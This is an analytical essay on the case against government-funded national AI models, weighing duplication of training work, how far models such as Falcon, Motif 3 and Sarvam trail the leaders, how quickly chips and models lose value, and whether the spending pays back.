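# The case against national AI models: duplication, depreciation and weak returns

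## What do critics of national AI models object to?

Sovereign AI is any government-backed effort to build AI computing, models or data under national control. Companies in the United States and China have developed nearly all of the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given date, and many other governments want to depend on those companies less. They also want to keep sensitive data at home, attract investment and get a chatbot that handles the national language. Few use the term to mean complete self-sufficiency. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) defines it as a spectrum of strategies for making independent decisions about AI. Project Liberty's *Building Digital Infrastructure Ready for the AI Era* gathered the views of 13 governments, and none believed that a country could own the whole AI stack, from chips to applications, by itself.

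Some analysts, investors and economists think much of the spending on national AI is wasteful. They object mainly to national models, which are AI models that governments build or adapt with public money or public computers to serve their own countries.

### What the money buys

*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is the fullest count of these purchases. It sorts projects by what the government pays for. Some governments buy compute, the chips and machines that train and run AI. Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud is a large example, with a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. Some governments pay for a model, as Switzerland did with Apertus. A few pay for data, such as a national collection of text for developers to train on.

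The cost of a model project depends heavily on whether the team trains a model from scratch or fine-tunes an existing one. Training from scratch means adjusting a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, over trillions of words. The Korean company SK Telecom used between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days, or roughly two to three million chip-hours, to train A.X K1, a government-sponsored model, on some ten trillion word fragments. Fine-tuning is much cheaper. A team takes a finished model, usually an open-weight one whose parameters anyone can download, and trains it further on a small set of data, such as court rulings or text in a local language. The new model inherits most of the original's abilities along with its faults.

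By mid-2026 there were 184 sovereign AI projects in 67 countries, up from one project in January 2023, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Infrastructure makes up 59% of them, models 32% and data 9%. Two-fifths of the countries have only one project. Spending is even more concentrated, with the ten largest spenders accounting for about 90% of the disclosed total, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. These spending shares require caution because CNAS adds together announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, which its source documents do not consistently separate. A country can therefore rank high by promising a lot, even if it builds little.

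CNAS's two pages also give different figures for the share of national models trained from scratch. The index lists 21 such projects as of June 2026, a third of the roughly 63 model projects. The August commentary puts the share at about 40%. The index's count is the better figure because it comes with a date and a total. By that count, the critics' harshest objections apply to about one in nine sovereign AI projects.

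### Four separate claims

The case against national models usually arrives as a single complaint, but it contains four claims:

1. Countries repeat work that others have already done.
2. The resulting models trail the leaders.
3. The assets, chips as well as models, lose value quickly.
4. The same money would earn more elsewhere.

The objections about duplication, depreciation and weak returns can apply separately. Twenty countries could each train an excellent model and still have paid twenty times for much the same thing. A model for a language that nobody else serves might duplicate very little and still be far behind other models. Rapid depreciation also affects OpenAI and Google, so it isn't evidence about whether a national model is any good, but it does shorten the time the owner has to get a return.

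The claim that the money has better uses matters most to a finance ministry, and it depends least on the other three. Even an original, first-rate and long-lived model could be the wrong choice if spending on hospitals or power lines would have returned more. A mediocre copy could still be worth the money if it kept essential services running when a foreign supplier cut the country off. A poor benchmark score therefore doesn't settle whether a national model was worth buying.

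### Who makes the case

Catherine Thorbecke (2025), a Bloomberg Opinion columnist on Asian technology, argues in the *Taipei Times* mainly that most countries lag behind the leading AI developers and could put the money to better use. She warned in September that building large general models would be "an expensive exercise in futility" for most countries. She recommends that governments fund tools in healthcare, finance and public services, run foreign models on local machines, and work on diffusion, the spread of AI into everyday use across the economy.

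The investor Nathan Benaich puts more emphasis on loss of value. In *'Sovereign AI' is political branding* (2025), he observed that developers now surpass one another's models in quarterly releases, faster than governments can make policy. He still supports public spending on AI independence, but wants more of it to go to expert data, open-source engineering tools and "good enough" alternatives to Nvidia's chips, which would also be expensive.

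In *For Most Countries, AI Resilience Is More Important Than AI Sovereignty*, the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG, 2026) calls full self-sufficiency an illusion and warns that a change in AI methods could strand huge investments. Its conclusion is milder than this language suggests, since it writes that its cases "are not arguments against partial plays". Judging by what the 13 governments told Project Liberty, few officials still believe in full self-sufficiency. One of BCG's main examples, the Australian language model Matilda, is a private venture, so it is weak evidence of wasted public money. The report does show how hard it is to maintain a model: "You can nationalize the artifact, but not the capability." Matilda's backers now accept that they need global suppliers and foreign training data to stay competitive.

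An undated United States Studies Centre piece, apparently from 2024, also discusses Australia. It makes the familiar points about capital and computing, and notes that other techniques could supplant the models Australia would be paying for. It also warns that if many states build at once, there could be too many models, and governments could dump the surplus abroad, where cheap AI would also reach criminals. That is a concern about safety rather than wasted money, since a glut seems good for a country that only buys AI.

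Few academic economists have made the case at any length, and those who come closest reach a different conclusion from the columnists. In July 2025, the economist Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo, a board member of an asset manager, called a "sovereign" European AI a "costly mistake". They argued in *The smart second mover* that nobody knows which layer of the stack will make the money, and that Europe, where energy costs two to three times as much as in America, is unlikely to catch up anyway. In May 2026 they still thought models were a poor business, because a customer can switch supplier by changing a setting. But in *Three theses on AI value capture* they proposed that middle powers (countries with some influence, other than the US and China) jointly fund an open model slightly behind the frontier, as insurance against rationing or lock-in.

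Diane Coyle, professor of public policy at Cambridge, co-wrote a similar proposal, *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025). So both economists want governments to pay for a model, but they object to each government paying for its own. *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* (2024), from the think tank Bruegel, makes the purer case for building on other people's models, arguing that European firms can raise productivity with specialised applications at far lower cost.

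### What countries repeat, and what they don't

Duplication is a stronger objection to models than to data centres. Two data centres provide twice the computing of one, because a chip running a Korean job cannot run a Swiss one at the same time. But a trained model can be copied for almost nothing, so a second general model of similar quality adds little value.

Suppose the general part of a model costs G, and adapting it to one country costs L. If n countries each do everything alone, they spend n(G + L) in total, compared with G + nL if they share the general part. Working alone therefore costs them an extra (n − 1)G, since the local work costs nL either way.

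Most of the expense of training from scratch belongs to G. It includes collecting and cleaning text, the long training run, and the engineering that keeps a thousand or more chips working in step. Since most of the data behind frontier models is already public, as *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) points out, separate teams gather many of the same pages. When the Mongolian company Egune AI released its first model in 2023, the model had little of the general knowledge that this work provides and that every large developer already had. Its founder told Thorbecke that it wrote Mongolian poetry very well, "but its general knowledge was almost zero."

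Collecting local data does not duplicate existing work. Foreign companies have little reason to collect Mongolian text for so small a market, and court archives and health records are hard for outsiders to assemble. The Māori organisation Te Hiku Media built a speech dataset for its own language, which it licenses on terms that benefit the community. But the need for local data is a weak argument for training a model from scratch, because a government can use the same data to fine-tune an existing one.

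It is harder to criticize staff training as duplication, because engineers learn to train a large model by training one, and a Swiss team gains little of that skill from a Korean run. It is less certain that the country keeps the skills it paid for. Bruegel notes that the EU trains AI researchers well, but much of the benefit goes to the United States.

The repetition probably wastes less money than the rhetoric implies. Tan and colleagues mention $30 million as a typical government investment in a new public model. Twenty-one models at that price would cost $630 million, less than a fifth of the budget for Abu Dhabi's cloud. This is a crude estimate, and A.X K1, with 519 billion parameters, may well have cost more than $30 million. But about two-thirds of the models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model.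 Countries can afford to duplicate one another's work because their models are small. If each of them aimed at the frontier, the duplication would become ruinously expensive. At the present scale, I'd put more weight on another complaint by Tan and colleagues, that publicly funded models often go unused.

Some repetition is also deliberate. South Korea sponsored a contest among five companies to build its national model, and when nobody knows which team will succeed, five attempts improve the odds of one good result. That defence applies within a programme that picks winners, but not to national models worldwide, since no government has to drop its own model when another country's turns out better.

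The duplication argument also has a political version. In *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy*, Christoph (2026), a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, proposes that finance ministries ask how much bargaining power a purchase creates, since a capability that many others have creates none. Christoph would move Apertus to the research or standards budget because its makers released it openly, so Switzerland has nothing to withhold.

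This test seems too narrow. A country also bargains better when it can walk away, and a fallback helps with that even if its neighbours have one too. *Against Comparative Advantage*, a 2026 essay by a former member of the UK government's Foundation Model Taskforce, makes this case, although the taskforce itself had rejected a "BritGPT" as poor value. Anyone can already download a fallback for free, but the essay argues that free releases may not last, since Alibaba kept its two latest Qwen models closed, and that security services can hardly rely on Chinese models that might contain hidden backdoors. How much a national model adds therefore depends on how good the free alternatives remain.

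### Could countries pool their money?

If the problem is that many states pay for the same general training, they could share the cost. Tan and colleagues cite the precedent of Airbus, which European governments formed when their separate national aircraft makers could not compete with Boeing. A joint company would do the general training and offer one product, while national bodies would adapt the model to local languages, run it in local data centres and deal with the public. The *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* says that European and similar countries could probably produce a frontier model within a few years by pooling their computing, though staying at the frontier would take much more investment. It also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the US and China, but those who have left may not be willing to move back.

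The proposals differ on how good the joint model has to be, and the cost depends heavily on that. Garicano and Saa-Requejo consider a model one or two tiers behind the frontier affordable. In a June 2026 interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, the Carnegie fellow Anton Leicht estimated that a true frontier model would take about $500 billion over four years and some three million advanced chips. He thinks rich democracies could find the money but probably won't. He thinks no treasury would happily borrow for a project with no clear customers. Washington could respond with tariffs, or withhold the chips and coding tools the project would need at the start. Britain, Japan and South Korea might prefer their own deals with the Americans.

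A jointly owned AI company would also be hard to run. National laboratories compete with one another for funding and prestige, and Tan and colleagues expect members to interfere in the company's decisions. They advise starting with four labs rather than twenty, and worry that Europe's existing research consortia have too many separate agendas to produce something people will use. GAIA-X, a shared European cloud scheme, got bogged down in governance committees, according to BCG. EuroHPC is a more encouraging precedent. Through it, European states jointly pay for supercomputers that researchers can already book. Sharing machines may be easier than sharing a model, though, because members can divide up computer time but would have to agree on a single design for a model.

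Pooling would replace many general models with one, but that model would still duplicate much of what free open-weight models already do, so the partners would have to want it as insurance. Releasing it openly would at least let each partner keep a working copy if the partnership broke up. *Against Comparative Advantage* suggests that, because coordination is costly and the partners would quarrel over the benefits, countries should start with national labs, link them informally and perhaps merge them later. This is easier to begin, but countries would pay for the duplication before any merger.

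## How far do national models trail the leaders?

Almost every national model is well behind the best American systems, but the size of the gap varies widely. The gap is smaller against free open-weight models, which are the realistic alternative for a government that wants to run AI on its own machines.

### BLOOM, a research project on French computers

BLOOM came out in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT. BigScience, an open collaboration, trained it over 117 days on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer south of Paris. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, helped start the project. According to the company's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022), French research agencies granted computer time worth about €3 million. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, and its training text covered 46 human languages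 and 13 programming languages.

Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) reported in *BLOOM* that their model was roughly level with the original GPT-3 from 2020 on HELM, a collection of English-language tests. It was behind newer models, including OPT, a Meta model of almost the same size. When both models summarised articles in nine languages, BLOOM did better than OPT, which Le Scao and colleagues credited to its multilingual training. It was still very poor in languages with little training text, for example when translating between Swahili and Yoruba.

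BLOOM was an international project for which France supplied the computer, so it should not be counted as a failed national model. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries signed up, and the largest group came from the United States. They wanted a large model that outside researchers could inspect and a public record of how to build one. BLOOM shows that a few million euros of publicly funded computer time could buy a model that was about two years behind the leaders in English but more useful in languages the leaders had neglected.

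### Falcon and Jais in the Emirates

Falcon is a fairer test because a government institute built it to compete. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research arm of the Abu Dhabi government, trained Falcon-180B on 3.5 trillion tokens (word fragments), nearly ten times as many as BLOOM. It used up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips rented from Amazon. Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023), in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, placed the model among the three best language models in the world, alongside GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 Large.

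Falcon's makers found it close to PaLM-2 Large rather than ahead of it, and they compared it with GPT-4 on only a limited set of tasks. The training text was mostly English web pages, so the first large Falcon did little for Arabic.

The UAE's Falcon topped Hugging Face's ranking of open models in 2023, but by April 2025 it was outside the top 500, according to *UAE's Falcon Arabic AI model to outcompete Middle East rivals*, a Bloomberg story in Gulf News. That rank exaggerates how many developers had overtaken Falcon, because anyone could enter a fine-tuned or merged version of somebody else's model. Bloomberg didn't report how many of the entries were copies. Still, the story names Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek as developers whose free models Falcon had struggled to match.

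TII has since concentrated on smaller models. In 2025 it released Falcon Arabic, trained on formal Arabic and regional dialects, and Falcon H1, which it said beat models of similar size from Meta and Alibaba. An Arabic version of H1 followed in January 2026, with up to 34 billion parameters. Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index* reports that, in TII's comparison, the largest version beat Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on an Arabic leaderboard, although both were more than twice its size. Both models had been out for over a year, so the result is better evidence of efficiency than of parity with the leaders.

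The Emirati technology group G42, which had backed the Arabic model Jais, changed course more sharply. By 2025 it had turned to customising models from companies such as OpenAI, according to Circuit's *Mideast companies reconsider the high cost of AI leadership*. This may be stronger evidence than a leaderboard, because G42 had the money to continue but thought it could do better with its data centres and its stakes in American developers. The retreat wasn't complete, however, as Middle East AI News lists an Emirati Jais 2 among the models in use in 2026.

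### How much computing went into them

Part of the gap comes from how much computation goes into training each model. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. About two go to making the model's prediction and about four to working out how to correct the model.

For Falcon-180B:

6 × (180 × 10⁹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations

Almazrouei and colleagues report the compute as 43,500 petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the total is the same 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

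SK Telecom's A.X K1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. The formula therefore uses only the active parameters, about 33 billion out of 519 billion. The table also includes Apertus, which two Swiss technical universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. All four results are estimates.

| Model | Parameters active per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
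|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| A.X K1 | 33 billion | about 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Falcon-180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus (largest version) | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

The Korean figure fits the two to three million chip-hours that SK Telecom used. Together they imply that each chip averaged roughly 200 to 300 trillion useful operations a second, which is realistic for recent Nvidia hardware.

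A.X K1 took about half as much computing to train as Falcon-180B, a model more than two years older. The effort was therefore smaller than its 519 billion parameters suggest, though this doesn't make the model worse, because developers have learned to get more from each operation. These computing estimates leave out failed experiments and trial runs, which can be large. BLOOM's final run caused only about 37% of the carbon emissions from the project's computing.

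The leading American companies don't publish their models' parameter and token counts, so a matching figure for a 2026 frontier model is hard to give. Almazrouei and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2023, when they estimated that open models were about 18 months behind closed ones in training compute. Chip counts give a rough sense of the current gap. Each Korean team still in the national contest has about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Anton Leicht thought a four-year frontier programme would need three million chips, and even a small fraction of that number would far exceed what each team has.

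### South Korea's contest

In June 2025 South Korea's science ministry launched a competition to build a national model with at least 95% of the performance of the leading global ones (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). According to Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, fifteen groups entered and five won chips, data and money for recruiting researchers abroad, from a total budget of about $350 million. Evaluations about every six months would then cut the field until two remained.

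The first cut, in January 2026, removed two teams. NC AI finished last, and the ministry disqualified Naver for using image and audio components from Alibaba's Qwen models. Motif Technologies, a startup with fewer than 30 people, won the empty place in a supplementary round.

All four remaining teams released new models in July. In August, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, scored them on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. *Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han and Kim, 2026) gives the Korean scores, and Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) gives the American scores from the same month.

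| Model | Developer | Score, August 2026 | Share of top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | Anthropic, US | 63 | 100% |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic, US | 62 | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, US | 61 | 97% |
| Motif 3 | Motif, Korea | 47 | 75% |
| Solar Open2 | Upstage, Korea | 37 | 59% |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom, Korea | 35 | 56% |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG, Korea | 31 | 49% |

None of the four was near 95%. (Money Today puts the target at 57 points, but 95% of 63 is nearly 60.) The percentages are only a rough guide, since a model with half the points is not obviously half as capable. The gap in points is a more practical measure. In the experience of Kan and colleagues, a gap of ten points or more on this index has almost always come with a step change in capability, like the one between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. By that measure, Motif 3 was more than one step behind Claude Opus, and LG's model was about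 three steps behind.

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said in August that it had narrowed since the first round (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). At the same briefing, he raised the possibility of restructuring the project because the frontier was moving so fast. SK Telecom reported that A.X K2 scored an average of 32 percentage points higher than A.X K1 across 14 benchmarks (Ahn and Seo, 2026, *LG, SK Telecom and Upstage clear the second round*). LG's first K-EXAONE scored 32 on the Intelligence Index in January (The Korea Times, 2026), but its successor scored 31 in August. LG may still have made progress, because Artificial Analysis revises the index and scores from different months may not be comparable.

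Motif 3 looks much better against other open models. Kan and colleagues call it the best open model from outside China, ahead of the strongest American ones, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Thinking Machines' Inkling. They estimate that its computing, including experiments, cost about $15 million. That is half the $30 million Tan and colleagues give for a typical public model, although the $15 million excludes salaries and data. The ministry ranked Motif 3 tenth in the world and first outside the US and China. It is the best evidence so far that a country can build a good independent fallback without spending billions.

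The ministry then dropped Motif from the contest. Benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 points, expert reviews for 35 and user tests for 25. Converting Intelligence Index scores into benchmark points shrank Motif's 16-point lead over LG to four. Users gave Motif 14.1 points out of 25, against an average of 17.6 for the four teams. Motif may have tuned its model to the benchmarks, and people may have found it less helpful in practice. Or the testers may have preferred famous companies, since the tests were not blind, as Kan and colleagues point out. The tests involved 49 professional users and fewer than 200 members of the public, and the ministry didn't disclose their tasks, so the results can't establish which explanation is right. They are still a reason not to judge Motif 3 by its 47 points alone.

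By October the government had added a second project. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that it plans to invest 4.7 trillion won, mostly in 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, and that private companies will match the sum. The government's investment would be ten times the budget of the original contest, but the aim is in one respect more modest. Ahn (2026), in *Vice Minister Ryu: the national model project will continue*, reports that Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the American companies and said Korea could aim for a model close to China's best.

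The ministry blames the change of plan on how fast the leaders have advanced, especially since Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, replied that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the project began. He has a point, because a target set as a percentage of the leaders' performance rises whenever they improve, even if the allotment of chips is fixed. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes a related objection to the new project from Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University, who said that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different." He wants the government to decide what the new model is for, and how long it will take, before paying for it.

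### India's Sarvam

Few countries have come as close as South Korea. Sarvam AI trained its 105B model from scratch in India, on computers that the government's IndiaAI Mission provided. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gave it 18 points in April. Its gap with Claude Opus is a poor measure of the team's skill because the resources were so unequal, but it also trailed free models of about its own size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B scored 33, Mistral Small 4 scored 27 and China's GLM-4.5-Air scored 23.

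Those comparisons allow a rough estimate of the delay. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B in August 2025 and Sarvam announced its model in February 2026, so Sarvam was at least six months behind in its size class. The gap was probably longer, because Sarvam's model scored only a little over half as high as OpenAI's. Sarvam's model did worst at difficult coding in a computer terminal, where it completed 1.5% of tasks, compared with 20.5% for GLM-4.5-Air. It also made up a lot of facts because it tended to answer questions it should have declined.

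Sarvam did improve quickly after it began training from scratch. Its previous model, a fine-tuned version of Mistral Small from the French company Mistral, had scored only 8. The new model also beat GLM-4.5-Air on agentic tasks, which take several steps to complete. It supports 22 Indian languages, but none of the sub-scores that Artificial Analysis reported for it measure this ability. Its standing in late 2026 is uncertain, because Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam* page now uses a newer version of the index and shows no score for the model.

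### Good enough for the job

The Emirates' Falcon H1 came first in a different kind of ranking, the Sovereign AI LLM Index, for which the market research firm Counterpoint assessed 170 models in more than 80 countries. According to Middle East AI News, Counterpoint measured government-led ownership, whether the developer built the model from the ground up, depth in the local language, and use in real services. Falcon H1 scored well on use in real services partly because Abu Dhabi has built it into TAMM, its app for public services.

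General capability is not one of the four criteria in Counterpoint's index, so a model can lead the index and still be far behind in capability. South Korea, which has the strongest model outside the US and China, ranks below the United Arab Emirates. The index is useful for finding out who controls a model and whether anyone uses it, but it does not answer the complaint that national models perform poorly.

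The better defence of national models is that many jobs don't need a frontier model. Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's science minister, defended the original contest by arguing that industry needs AI suited to each field's demands for cost, speed, security and specialisation. SK Telecom has already supplied A.X K1 for defence work. In Switzerland, the canton of Ticino used a fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and it outperformed one of Meta's Llama models. A closed American model's score doesn't matter to an office that can't send its files to a foreign company.

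This defence works as long as the job stays the same and nothing better is available on the same terms. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects Korean companies and public bodies to abandon the national models if the new frontier project succeeds. Free foreign models could also replace national ones. Ticino could have run Llama on its own machines, and a newer open-weight model with the same fine-tuning might have outperformed both Llama and Apertus. The translations show that Apertus was good enough for the canton, but only a test against the best free model available at the time could show whether the canton needed a Swiss one.

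## Does the spending pay back before it loses its value?

A chip can still earn good rent four years after its launch, while a model can lose most of its commercial value within a year. Critics often conflate these rates of depreciation, which makes data centres look like a worse investment than they have been recently.

### Chips

Accountants spread the price of a chip over the years its owner expects to use it, commonly five or six for large cloud companies. A $100 million purchase of chips adds $20 million to annual costs if spread over five years, but about $33 million if spread over three, so assuming a longer life raises the profit a company reports now. The investor Michael Burry accused the technology giants of overstating how long their chips will last, and so understating their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026). His fund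 was betting against Nvidia's shares, so he stood to gain if investors believed him.

Rents are a better guide than book values to what a chip is worth. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, rented for about $3.11 an hour in November 2026, 星島日報 reports. That was nearly 60% more than a year earlier, which implies a rent of about $1.95 in late 2025. The rent was above $3.11 when the index began in September 2024, so it fell by more than a third in a little over a year and then rose again. CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia chips, told investors that prices for its A100 and H100 families rose by 30% to 50% in one quarter.

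The exact rental price of an H100 is uncertain. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). But a separate index from Ornn, a firm that sells data on computing prices, also rose, from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to early September. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, attributes the rise to a shortage of newer chips, which sends customers back to old ones.

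Cost figures in Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* fit that explanation. When running one of Meta's older models at full use, a rented H100 produced a million tokens for $0.26 and a newer B200 did it for $0.16. Few customers would pay 60% more for the same output if they could easily get B200s, so the H100's rent would have to fall by nearly 40% to match the B200's cost per token. This is a rough estimate from one model, but it suggests that the H100 will lose much of its current value if supply catches up with demand.

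The even older A100 gives the best reason to expect chips to have a long working life. According to Ornn, its occupancy rose from 74% to 90% between March and September 2026, even though providers offered 13% more A100s. Ornn's analysts estimate the rent on a five-year contract at 80% of the one-month rate, although the A100 family would be more than eleven years old by the end and nobody has to trade at that estimate. The A100 also runs some small open-weight models cheaply, so a government that buys chips for training can probably use them for inference later.

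For 2026, then, the critics were wrong about chips. They may yet be right about chips bought at the top of a shortage.

### Models

The evidence on models supports the critics much more strongly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest price at which any model could reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

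Suppose a national AI company launches a service at a price of 1.00. If rivals cut their prices 13-fold a year, they will sell the same quality for about 0.08 after one year and about 0.006 after two. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower fall, five- to tenfold a year, so the table also shows a fivefold fall. The last two columns show the book value of chips if their owner writes them off by an equal amount each year.

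| Time since launch | Rivals' price, falling 13-fold a year | Rivals' price, falling 5-fold a year | Chips, five-year life | Chips, three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 year | 0.08 | 0.20 | 80% | 67% |
| 2 years | 0.006 | 0.04 | 60% | 33% |

Even the slowest price fall is much steeper than the write-off that chip sceptics would prefer.

A constant rate is a simplification. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall at a rate of 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but only 4.7-fold two years later. Most national models trail the leaders, so they launch after the steepest price declines. A year after launch, a model that started two years behind might face rival prices at 0.21 of their level at launch, instead of 0.08. The slower decline does little to help its owner, because rivals will already have cut the price of that performance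 more than a hundredfold before the launch.

Falling prices make it hard to recover the cost from customers. A company that matched a 13-fold price cut every year would have to sell 13 times as much each year to keep its revenue steady. It would also face cheap competitors from the start. In May 2026, China's open-weight Kimi K2.6 cost $1.71 per million tokens, compared with $11.25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to *The Great Divide*, a BCG report (Lang, Duranton and colleagues, 2026).

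A model can lose market value and still be as useful as before. One that translates court documents well today will translate them just as well in three years. Its owner also benefits as chips get cheaper and the software for running it improves, but these can explain only part of the trend, since Roodman and Bye found that the price of a benchmark score fell six times faster than the price of computing. The depreciation argument is therefore strongest against a model that has to earn money, and much weaker against one that a ministry keeps for files it can't send abroad.

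### Is it better to wait?

Epoch's figure is the price of using a model, so it can't show how much a government would save by training one later. Training does seem to be getting cheaper. In *Buy versus Build an LLM*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model whose developers reported a training cost of about $5.6 million, roughly a tenth of what earlier efforts near the frontier had cost. They think a government might reasonably buy now and build in a few years. Free models also improve in the meantime. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier.

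Waiting is worthwhile if it saves more than the benefit the country gives up. For example, if a model that costs $30 million to train today will cost half as much within a year, building it now makes sense only if it would provide over $15 million more benefit in that first year than the free alternatives. As training costs fall, the benefit needed to justify building gets smaller, but better free models also reduce the benefit a national model would add, so a government could keep waiting for a long time.

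Lu and colleagues argue that a country that puts off learning to train models may find it harder to catch up later, even when computing is cheap. They call this capability debt. They suggest small pilots, which teach the skills and preserve the option of training models later. Singapore did roughly this with SEA-LION, a government-funded family of models for Southeast Asian languages. The team trained two small models from scratch in 2023, largely to learn how. For the next two versions it adapted open models, and for the fourth it cut the largest size from 70 billion parameters to 27 billion because users in the region struggled with the cost of running big models.

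### What the projects cost and what they return

A national model costs more than its final training run. Lu and colleagues say governments should also count hardware, data, staff, electricity and failed experiments. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that all the computing in a model's development comes to 1.2 to 4 times the final run. Commercial developers replace their models within months to about a year, so the budget also has to cover successors. For the option of buying access to a model instead, governments should count usage fees, security reviews, the cost of switching suppliers, and the risk that a supplier raises its prices once a department depends on it.

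The same paper gives the chip-hours behind Apertus and SEA-LION. Valued at the September 2026 rents that 정 reports, $3.28 an hour for an H100 and $4.56 for its successor, the H200, they come to:

| Model | How the team made it | Chip-hours | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | From scratch | 6 million (H200) | $27 million |
| SEA-LION v3, 70 billion | Further training of Meta's Llama | 12,800 (H200) and 63,360 (H100) | $270,000 |
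| SEA-LION, 9 billion | Further training of Google's Gemma | 1,350 (H100) | $4,400 |

Training from scratch took about a hundred times as much computing, by value, as adapting a model of the same size. These are rental values, since Switzerland already owned the supercomputer. With development included, the Swiss figure would be between $33 million and $110 million. India's commitment to a single model may be larger. *For Most Countries, AI Sovereignty Is an Illusion. Resilience Is Real* (Lang, Langione and colleagues, 2026) reports that India allocated 4,096 H100s to one 70-billion-parameter Indian-language model. At the same rates, that many chips would cost nearly $10 million a month to rent.

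At GPT-5.5's price, $27 million would buy about 2.4 trillion tokens, or about 270,000 for each of Switzerland's nine million residents. At Kimi's price, it would buy nearly seven times as many. Apertus also costs extra to run, so it looks bad in a purely commercial comparison.

A comparison based on staff time is more favorable. Written off over two years, $27 million is about $13.7 million a year. If an official's hour costs $60, about 5,000 officials would each have to save an hour a week to cover that, which seems achievable for a national government. But a free open-weight model on the same machines would save most of that hour. If Apertus saves each official only six minutes a week more than the free model, 50,000 officials would have to use it to cover the same amount. The return therefore depends on how much more time Apertus saves, and that difference is smallest where a free model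 already handles the language well.

Few of the available figures show whether spending on national AI models pays back before the models lose their value. Mongolia's Egune AI had about 20,000 daily users in September 2025, or roughly 0.6% of the population, while ChatGPT had around 700 million weekly users. Egune's customers included the country's second-largest commercial bank, but its founder told Thorbecke, whose column ran in the Taipei Times, that the company was still working out how "to make profits, not losses". Its troubles show that proficiency in the local language isn't enough to win a large audience. But Egune is short of chips and money and operates in a very small market, so its results don't indicate what a well-funded state project would achieve.

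State-backed models face the same competition for users. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had 88% of the market for selling model access to businesses, according to a 2025 survey that Lu and colleagues cite. They conclude that governments should aim their models at work the market neglects. Some of them led the Apertus and SEA-LION projects, so they are hardly hostile to national models. There is evidence that people use the national models deployed in public services, such as Falcon in Abu Dhabi's app and Apertus in Ticino, but it does not show what those models are worth.

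One of the clearer measurements comes from SkillsFuture Singapore, a public training agency that combined a purchased model with its own private database to analyse 30,000 customer cases a quarter. Lu and colleagues report that the analysis was 62.5 times faster than before. The figure measures speed, not money, but the example shows that an agency can keep its data private without training a model.

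### Would the money do more if it paid for adoption?

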